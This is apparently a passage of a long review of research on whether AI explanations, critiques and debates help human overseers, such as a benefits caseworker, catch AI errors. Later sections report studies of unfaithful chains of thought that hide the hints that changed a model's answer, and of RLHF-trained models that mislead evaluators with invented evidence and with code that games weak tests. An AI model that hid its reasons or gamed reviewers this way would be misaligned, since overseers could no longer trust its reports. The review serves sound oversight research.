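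Mazes, however, are an unusually favourable test of explanations. Every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, whereas a real system can misread a bank statement and then reason correctly from the misreading. Some participants also enjoyed the puzzles, which is less likely among caseworkers with a backlog of claims.

The researchers had started with a more realistic task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text and the AI highlighted the answer it had found. The effects did not look large, so the researchers stopped early and switched to mazes. They suspect that even the hard version, with five paragraphs, was too easy to skim. That explanation fits the cost-benefit model, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The clearest evidence for checkable explanations therefore comes from a task chosen after a more realistic one did not seem to produce large effects.

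Stanford HAI quotes Vasconcelos as saying that developers have few explanation methods for which checking the explanation takes substantially less work than doing the task by hand, and that "maybe we need to build some."

### Are checkable explanations the only useful ones?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Showing how the system reached its answer may help engineers debug the system or auditors examine it, but they think this rarely helps someone decide a single case.

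They compare useful explanations to certificates in computer science, which are solutions that anyone can check quickly even though finding them may take an impractically long time. For example, it can be very hard to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a finished colouring takes only one look at each connection. A good explanation likewise lets a person check an answer that the AI has done the work of finding.

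Fok and Weld's theory makes predictions that researchers could test. Suppose an AI tells a person which of three exits has the shortest route. Fok and Weld predict that showing the route to the AI's chosen exit won't help much, because the person still doesn't know how long the other routes are. Showing the shortest route to each exit should help, because the person can then compare them. They also think a path with its last tenth missing would still be useful, because an explanation only has to make checking easy enough.

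The evidence is 29 results from earlier studies, classified by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people and the AI together did better than either alone.

| | Results | Beat both the person and the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | Yes, in all 5 |
| Explanation did not allow verification | 21 | No |
| Explanation did not allow verification | 3 | Yes, but people did so without explanations too |

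The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Requiring the person and AI together to outperform either one alone is also a demanding standard. A caseworker who caught 14 errors instead of 10 would be a better overseer even if the AI alone were still more accurate.

One of the 24 results they classed as not allowing verification came from Law School Admission Test (LSAT) questions with written explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest counterexample, in a newer experiment that gave such questions to 80 students. Each student answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. The researchers randomly assigned 20 students to each kind of help.

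| What students saw besides the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Rationale written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's rationales followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Compliance can't explain this, because it would have reduced the corrections. Students with rationales also did better than the AI, which scored 60%. The study had no group without AI help, so we can't tell whether they did better than people working alone. Still, this is among the best results for rationales in the experiments discussed so far.

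Fok and Weld could reply that these rationales were checkable, since an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it and a student can compare each step of the argument with the text. They may well be right, but if an explanation counts as checkable whenever it turns out to help, no experiment could contradict the theory. A fair test, which Cohen and colleagues did not run, would first measure how long people take to check an explanation and to solve the problem, then predict which explanations will help.

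Their result also needs to be replicated. Each group saw only 80 wrong answers, and students corrected 38 with rationales and 22 without. If every decision were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time, but each student made four decisions, so the probability is probably higher. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrections, one of which may be a copying error. To correct an answer, students had to find the right option as well as reject the AI's, so the rationales may have helped them solve the questions rather than notice that the AI was wrong.

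### Why the task matters

The same paper includes the experiment described earlier in which people caught fewer errors with rationales than with probabilities, though chance could explain the gap. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten hard visual puzzles, again with an AI that was right on six. In each puzzle, students had to work out the pattern in a grid of shapes with one panel missing. Students without AI answered 24.6% correctly, and those with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on the type of help. Adding rationales or anything else to the AI's answer did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer alone.

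A smaller experiment, with 27 students, separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Students solved each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw a rationale or a heat map. They could change their own answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
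| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate but not more confident. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that rationales help with logic questions but not with visual puzzles because a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem. To check a sentence about rotating triangles, the student has to turn it back into a picture and compare it with the grid. People had the same trouble with written directions in the maze experiments, where the directions didn't help either. On this view, how easily people can match an explanation to the case matters more than how clearly it is written.

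The comparison can't prove this, because other things changed along with the task. The rationales for visual puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes had trouble counting the shapes. On logic questions, students corrected more errors with ChatGPT-5's rationales than with the experts' explanations, although both were in plain language. They also rated ChatGPT-5's rationales clearer (4.4 against 3.7 out of 5). Deployers therefore can't assume an explanation that worked for one task or model will work for another.

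### Radiologists and chains of thought

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found the largest effect of explanations on specialists among the medical trials discussed here. In the trial, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, giving 2,020 assessments. They typed in their diagnoses rather than choosing from a list.

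The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three outputs from GPT-4:

- A bare answer, which averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason.
- A differential diagnosis, which listed five possible conditions in order of likelihood, with a short comment on each.
- A chain of thought, which set out the reasoning step by step before reaching a conclusion.

Radiologists who saw the AI's chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% range 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning made radiologists better at judging whether the AI was right. If so, this would be strong evidence for checkable explanations, and it comes from experts working in their own field.

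The detailed results don't support that conclusion. Radiologists accepted 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with a chain of thought. Of the wrong diagnoses that came without one, they accepted 30.6% when the accompanying text was also wrong and 25.0% when the text was right. The next table combines these figures, using counts calculated from the paper's percentages and group sizes.

| | Bare answer | Chain of thought |
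|---|---|---|
| Cases GPT-4 diagnosed correctly | 15 of 20 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Right diagnoses that radiologists followed | 320 of 360 (88.9%) | 340 of 368 (92.4%) |
| Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | 34 of 120 (28.3%) | 28 of 92 (30.4%) |
| Discernment (d') | 1.79 | 1.94 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Their discernment was slightly higher because they followed more of the correct diagnoses, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

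The 7.2-point advantage therefore came entirely from cases where radiologists reached the right diagnosis by following GPT-4. This happened in 73.9% of all assessments by radiologists who saw the chain of thought, compared with 66.7% for those who saw the bare answer. Roughly 4.4 of the 7.2 points arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and the other 2.8 because radiologists were more likely to follow it when it was right.

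Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this problem by comparing the groups only on cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format. On those cases, radiologists got 94.0% right with the chain of thought and 89.6% with the bare answer, which was not a significant difference. The percentages are consistent with a sample of just eight cases, and accuracy this high suggests that GPT-4 was right on most of them, so we can learn little from this comparison about catching errors.

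The chain of thought did come out ahead in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right (p = 0.016). This is the best evidence that the reasoning itself helped, but the adjustment can't show how. Participants following GPT-4's correct diagnoses more often would be enough to produce this result.

When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if its chain of thought was correct and 94.0% of the time if its chain of thought was flawed. If they had been checking the reasoning, they should also have followed the diagnosis less often when the reasoning was flawed.

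The trial shows that radiologists make better diagnoses with an AI that reasons step by step, but not that reading the reasoning helps them catch the AI's errors. To test that, researchers would need another group that saw the same diagnoses without the reasoning that produced them. If that group did just as well, a hospital could have GPT-4 reason at length and show the radiologist only its conclusion. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so the trial also gives no evidence that the radiologists improved on its accuracy.

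The results were more worrying when GPT-4 gave a differential diagnosis. Radiologists followed its first suggestion in 63.3% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong but the explanation was right, and in 80.0% of the cases where both were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing five options can create an illusion of completeness. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in this format, and some may have been harder to spot.

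### Sources and evidence

Language models can also show people the documents behind an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations, sources and inconsistencies together. Adding sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased their reliance on right ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation could also warn people that an answer was unreliable. According to the paper, sources probably won't help if they are low-quality or the links are broken.

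People may have benefited from the sources without reading them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had made sure that the linked pages were accurate. Warren and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from the sources' reputation rather than their content. The experiment with random citations showed that a citation can reassure people who never open it, so a benefit that depends on reputation may disappear when a system cites a respectable page that doesn't support its answer.

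Warren and colleagues made checking much easier in their own experiment, which is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. They asked 208 people to review an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. People could open two short evidence documents in the same window with one click. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was right on half the claims.

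Everyone had access to the evidence and could see how certain the AI was. The groups differed only in the explanation. One saw a rationale for the verdict, another saw a rationale for the AI's level of certainty, and a control group saw the verdict and certainty restated in a sentence.

| | No explanation | Rationale for the verdict | Rationale for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
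| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Discernment (d') | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations made no significant difference to which verdicts people used, but people shown a rationale were much less likely to open all the evidence. Across the whole experiment, people said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the explanation in 52%. Only three of the 208 participants never opened any evidence.

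People checked the evidence less but caught about as many errors as before, so the rationales may have summarised it well enough for them to safely skip some of it. Or people may have given up a safeguard that would have mattered with harder cases or more misleading rationales. Some participants used the rationale and the evidence together, and one wrote that reading the explanations helped them "spot errors in the AI's logic", though this only works if people still open the evidence.

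This experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped, because every group had it. The setting also encouraged people to check the evidence. In early trials, when the researchers asked only whether each claim was true, people concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. The documents were short, and people had up to five minutes for each claim, which is more time than staff in a benefits office usually have.

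People also judged the evidence by its appearance. The researchers had removed the sources' names, so participants looked for other signs of quality, and some trusted documents more when they contained statistics. A quotation full of figures could reassure a caseworker in the same way, so it needs to come with a source she can recognise and open.

People may not check a source even when it is relevant and accurate. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted two kinds of mistake in an AI assistant's advice on everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. In a pilot with 21 people, only one noticed a statement that contradicted a source the assistant had provided. Six noticed advice that broke a requirement in their instructions, such as having the lock installed within a week. The numbers are small, and most people missed both kinds of mistake. Still, comparing advice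 with instructions they had already read was probably less work than opening a source and looking for a contradiction. For the retired woman's claim, this suggests showing her taxi receipts and the rule on travel costs on the same screen as the recommendation, so the caseworker can compare them without opening another file.

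## Explanations that argue against the recommendation

A wrong recommendation often overlooks something, and its rationale then leaves out the same thing. The rationale for refusing the retired woman's claim states her income correctly but omits her taxi receipts. The caseworker could find the receipts herself, but people often don't open the sources they are given. A provider could instead have the system raise the objection itself.

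An explanation could argue against the recommendation in three ways. A contrastive explanation sets out the best case for a recommendation and the best case against it. A critique lists the recommendation's faults. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right.

### The case for and the case against

A language model writes a contrastive explanation by going through the same file twice, once to list reasons to refuse the claim and once to list reasons to pay it. For the retired woman's claim, the first text would cite her income and the second would cite her taxi fares to hospital.

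A model may argue equally well for a right or a wrong recommendation. But its case against the recommendation should be stronger when the recommendation is wrong, because the model then has real evidence to use. If the woman had no hospital appointments, the model would have to invent some or make a weak case. The caseworker could compare the arguments for and against and notice the difference in strength.

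In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 80 people. Each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote the explanations and judged 78% of the claims correctly. In the table, people "reject" the AI's verdict if they give the opposite answer, even if they never saw the verdict.

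| What people saw besides the claim | Wrong verdicts rejected (H) | Right verdicts rejected (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 54% | 21% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| One-sided explanation | 35% | 13% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Case for and case against | 56% | 27% | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 43% | 13% | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Si and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations reduce overreliance. People who saw the cases for and against the AI's verdict did reject many more wrong verdicts than people who saw a one-sided explanation, but they also rejected twice as many right ones. Their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones was almost the same, but their threshold for rejecting a verdict was much lower, so the contrastive explanations mainly made them comply less. Because the AI was usually right, their overall accuracy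 was also lower, at about 69% compared with 74%.

The experiment also hid the AI's verdict from people who saw both cases, but not from people who saw a one-sided explanation. Hiding the verdict could by itself have made people disagree with it more often.

The comparison between the two cases was less informative than it should have been, because GPT-3.5 could argue well for false claims. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. In the case against, GPT-3.5 correctly ranked him fifth, but in the case for, it repeated that he ranked third and cited Wikipedia, and some people believed it. In about 27% of the comments on how they had decided, people said that both texts gave the same answer, which happened when GPT-3.5 failed to argue for the other side. A newer model would probably fail less often, which would remove this useful clue.

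People who saw only the passages were about as accurate overall as those who saw one-sided explanations (73%), and their accuracy didn't drop as sharply when the AI was wrong. But they took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people who saw the explanations. With only 16 people in each group, the differences in discernment between the four kinds of help could easily be due to chance.

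### Lists of faults

A model produces a critique by reading a question and a proposed answer, then listing problems with the answer. A critique of the refusal might read, "The calculation deducts nothing for travel, but the file contains taxi receipts." The caseworker can check this in a minute. Critiques should improve discernment if checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, because the caseworker can act on the real faults and dismiss the false ones.

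Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people look for faults in summaries of passages up to about 3,000 words long. The researchers had asked writers to plant a hard-to-spot flaw in some of the summaries. Some of the people checking the summaries saw eight critiques from a language model. People found the planted flaws 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

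People who had critiques also reported more false faults, because they reported more faults in total and the share that was false barely changed. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the reported faults valid when critiques were available and 73% when they weren't. The figures imply that valid faults rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and false ones from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

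Every misleading summary had a flaw, so this test measures H but not F. People with critiques found fault with 78% of the model's ordinary summaries, compared with 54% for people without critiques. Some of those summaries may have been fine, and a lower threshold for finding fault could produce the same increase.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4-based critics on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The AI critics caught many more planted bugs than the reviewers did alone, but they also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints.

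An AI critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs but also raises more false alarms. Reviewers who started from the AI's critique did better than this trade-off would suggest. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone and included fewer false or trivial problems than the AI's critiques. The reviewers often deleted the AI's comments and less often added their own. This is good evidence that people can filter a critique, although their reviews still included more false bugs than reviews written without AI help.

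In another test, the critic looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported one, a second reviewer agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison makes the critiques look more effective than they were, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had singled out, which were probably worse to begin with.

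### Two debaters and a judge

A debate gives each side a chance to answer the other:

1. Two copies of a model each receive an answer to defend.
2. Both make an opening argument.
3. In later rounds, each reads the other's arguments and attacks them.
4. A person reads the transcript and picks an answer.

If the debater defending refusal ignores the taxi receipts, its opponent can point this out. If the first debater then objects that the receipts might be for shopping trips, the opponent can match their dates to the hospital appointments. Debate should therefore improve discernment if defending a false answer is harder than exposing one.

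Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story and could quote from it, but the human judges had not read it. A program marked each quotation that matched the text. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

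Judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and the two possible answers, 78% after hearing from a single adviser, and 88% after a debate. Asking the debaters questions did not make the judges more accurate.

The researchers read the transcript of every wrong judgment. In 74% of the errors with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent could supply that evidence. The most common problem in debates, present in 67% of the errors, was that the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

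The quotations were crucial. In a separate test with AI judges, accuracy was highest when the debaters could only quote, lower when they could both quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right.

### Debates about contested facts

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used factual claims about COVID-19, a more difficult subject than an unread story because people often already have strong opinions about it. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged a claim, discussed it with two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and judged it again. The researchers gave the models sources to cite and again assigned the single adviser the right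 or wrong answer at random.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debates but changed little with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate over a single adviser was 15 points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics, it was 5 points and not statistically significant.

The paper reports enough detail to calculate discernment. For the single adviser, H is the share of people who rejected its position when it was wrong, and F is the share who rejected it when it was right. In a debate, one side is always right and the other wrong, so H is the judges' accuracy, F is one minus that accuracy, and the threshold is always zero.

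| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing a single adviser | 60.9% | 38.1% | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| After hearing a single adviser | 37.4% | 16.1% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Before a debate | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.67 | 0 |
| After a debate | 70.1% | 29.9% | 1.05 | 0 |

The single adviser mostly produced compliance, while debate improved people's discernment. This is some of the best evidence that hearing the other side helps people judge. However, the same 68 people made all the judgments, so the estimates are less certain than they would be with 896 independent sessions.

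Debate's advantage in accuracy depends on the adviser being wrong half the time, and few offices would buy such an unreliable system. If people had responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 80% of the time, they would have been right about 75% of the time, which is more often than with debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. But even with a more reliable adviser, people would still have rejected only 37% of the wrong advice, so a deployer that wanted to catch errors could reasonably prefer debate.

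A newer experiment used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose significantly after they read a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

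These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. The percentages imply that only about 92 people read debates and 80 had a single adviser. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 points, with a standard error of about 8. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score is not clearly better than guessing.

### A false objection to a right answer

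A critic can also lead the caseworker to abandon a correct decision. If it finds fault with every recommendation, the mere presence of a critique doesn't help her tell which recommendations are wrong, and the same is true of rationales.

A critic that sometimes finds no fault is more useful. Suppose it objects to 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 12 of the 80 right ones. More than half of the 26 recommendations it objects to are wrong, compared with 8% of the other 74. The caseworker could spend most of her time on those 26 claims, but she might stop looking at the rest, six of which are also wrong. Saunders and colleagues found signs that models could tell an answer was poor without being able to say what was wrong with it, so a recommendation may be unsound even if the critic doesn't object to it.

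Rahman and colleagues found that people who started with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when a single adviser argued against it. In debates, where the other side defended their answer, they changed their minds only 12% to 20% of the time, depending on how confident they had been. A system that shows the caseworker a critique should probably also show her the best reply to it.

### When the better speaker is wrong

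In most of these debates, two copies of the same model argued against each other, so neither side was the better speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In some versions, they gave one side an unfair advantage by having it exploit the pull of first impressions, argue fallaciously, use jargon or pad its argument.

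Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The researchers gave the tricks to the right and wrong sides equally often, and the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% range 2.9 to 14.2). Individual tricks had effects of 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. For comparison, debate improved accuracy by 6.9 points in the COVID-19 experiment.

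The design probably exaggerates the danger. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged from the version without tricks, so the opponent never had a chance to point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. Exposing such tricks is a large part of an opponent's role. The experiment shows that people respond to unanswered rhetoric, even in a debate.

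Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate when the debaters on both sides became more persuasive, because greater skill helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. When a single adviser became more persuasive, accuracy fell. Persuasion may therefore be less dangerous when both sides are good at it, at least when they can quote from a verified text.

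### Missing information and missing skill

The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did well partly because the information they lacked was easy to supply. They could understand the story but hadn't read it, so a good quotation often settled the question. Much of the benefit in the fact-checking and COVID-19 experiments probably came from new information too. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text, but the model could still supply facts the participants didn't know. The researchers also note that the questions required little reasoning.

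A judge may also lack the skill to assess the arguments. In a debate about a long mathematical proof, for example, one side might say that step 40 fails and the other that it follows from step 12. A judge who can't follow either step can go only by the style of the arguments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that human judges may be unable to tell truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond their reasoning ability, or may lose track of a long debate.

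None of these debate experiments tested people on a task like that. The nearest evidence, from weak AI judges, is discouraging. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48% after it read the debates. Khan and colleagues found that weaker AI judges became less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. People may do better than small models, but there is little reason to assume the 88% accuracy on stories would carry over.

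People can sometimes tell when they are likely to judge wrongly. After debates about the stories, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. An office could send the remaining cases to someone else. Relying on confidence worked less well on Carro and colleagues' harder subjects, where even judges who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 were right only 75% of the time.

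The critique experiments depend less on hidden information. The people checking summaries had the whole passage, and the code reviewers had the code and could run it. They missed faults mainly because finding them was slow or difficult, and sometimes because they didn't know a particular software library. The caseworker's position is closer to theirs, since she has the woman's file and can look up the rules.

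A critique that points to the taxi receipts would therefore help the caseworker, even though it contains only information already in the file. A critique would help less if the claim depended on which of two conflicting rules applied to a taxi the woman had shared with a neighbour. A critic could quote both rules accurately, and two debaters could argue over them at length, without helping the caseworker decide which rule applies.

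## Whether the explanation reports what the system did

A critique that points to the taxi receipts helps the caseworker even if it has nothing to do with how the system reached its refusal. But the third premise of the case for explanations requires a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what actually produced the system's output.

An explanation can be checkable, or plausible enough to convince the reader, without being faithful.

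### A proof and a loan refusal

Suppose an AI states that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. Its proof is that every odd number is one more than an even number, so the sum is two even numbers plus 2. Anyone can check this proof, and it is valid whether the AI copied it from a textbook or found it after many failed attempts, even if the AI describes its method falsely.

Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. Most people who live there belong to one ethnic group, so the postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity. The system's explanation is "Income too low for the monthly repayments." The loan officer checks the income against the applicant's payslips and finds it correct and rather low. But the system approves people with the same income from other postcodes, which the officer can't tell from this applicant's file.

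The bank could find out by submitting the same application again with only the postcode changed. If the recommendation changes too, the postcode mattered, even if it doesn't appear in the rationale.

Overseers can therefore catch some errors, such as ignored receipts, misquoted rules and arithmetic mistakes, without a faithful explanation, by comparing the recommendation with the file and the rules. But they need a faithful explanation, or a separate test of the system, when the fault lies in how the system reaches its recommendations. It might discriminate, or rely on a detail that happened to coincide with the right answer in past cases, even though its recommendation in a particular case may be right.

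Nor does faithfulness make a recommendation correct, because a system that misreads a bank statement can faithfully report the wrong figure as its reason.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test faithfulness in much the same way as the bank could test for the postcode:

1. They ask a language model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
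3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They count how often the model's explanation acknowledges the hint.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the correct answers in a pattern. The models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought didn't mention it.

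In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, which could mislead readers who take length as a sign of care.

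Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, not counting a sixth hint that only reordered the options. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, but the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Hint acknowledged |
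|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag on the question marks this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new test counted acknowledgments more generously. Scoring also made a difference within Young's data. When an AI judge checked whether the reasoning showed the model relying on the professor hint, the acknowledgment rate was 53.9%. Counting any mention of the professor raised it to 97.3%.

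Every hint in this test also pointed to a wrong answer, which may make models look more faithful than they are. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and less than 2% of helpful ones. Models may be least likely to report shortcuts that usually give the right answer.

Suppose the postcode decides 10% of the bank's refusals, and the loan officer reads a rationale that doesn't mention it. If the system acknowledges the postcode 25% of the time when it matters, the chance that it decided this refusal falls only from 10% to 7.7%. If the system does so 69.7% of the time, the chance falls to 3.3%. The officer learns something from the omission, but not enough to rule out discrimination.

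### The reasoning and the visible answer

Overseers often see only the final answer and a short rationale, not the full chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) used almost the same set of cases and searched both the chain of thought and the final response for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
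| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In about two-thirds of cases, the visible answer contained no trace of the hint. The most extreme model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Its reasoning contained words related to the hint in 93.0% of 819 cases, but its visible answers never did.

The word search probably overstates this gap. It counted words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily turn up in other contexts across thousands of words of reasoning. Short answers also leave a lot out without any intent to conceal it. But the loan officer is no better off if the rationale left out the postcode just to fit on two lines.

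Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined illogical shortcuts that models took in ordinary use without presenting them as such. When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a separate session to look for illogical steps, it found one in each of the 13 answers where people had confirmed an error. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 answers, so it may just flag steps too readily. Either way, a reader who can follow the argument could catch such a step without knowing how the model reached its answer, as they could in a proof.

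### When training rewards approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one scores highly. This rewards answers that people approve of, which aren't always correct or faithful.

Suppose the provider of the benefits system rewarded it each time a caseworker accepted its answer. A rationale that claimed the retired woman had "no deductible expenses" would earn a reward if the caseworker accepted it. One that mentioned some unexplained taxi receipts would make the caseworker stop and perhaps override the refusal, in which case it would earn nothing. After many rounds, the system would write rationales that caseworkers were more likely to accept.

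In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can produce misleading explanations even when nobody asks for them. They compared two small language models before and after training. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. For the first, they tried two training signals, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the second, they imitated a hurried reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

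Thirty-five people then judged the answers, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and didn't know which version of the model had written it.

| Training signal | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All outputs misjudged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
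| General chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the system's outputs were barely more accurate, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. In the first row, people caught 35% of the wrong answers, down from 59%. Compliance alone can't explain this. Roughly half of the answers were right, so someone who accepted every answer would have misjudged about 50% of them, but people misjudged 58.5%.

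The trained models' arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One argument cited made-up statistics, and an evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing with it. The trained models' incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. People put in about as much effort as before, but three minutes isn't long enough to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), so they had to rely on the argument. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, their mistakes misled people far less often.

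### Problems with the experiment

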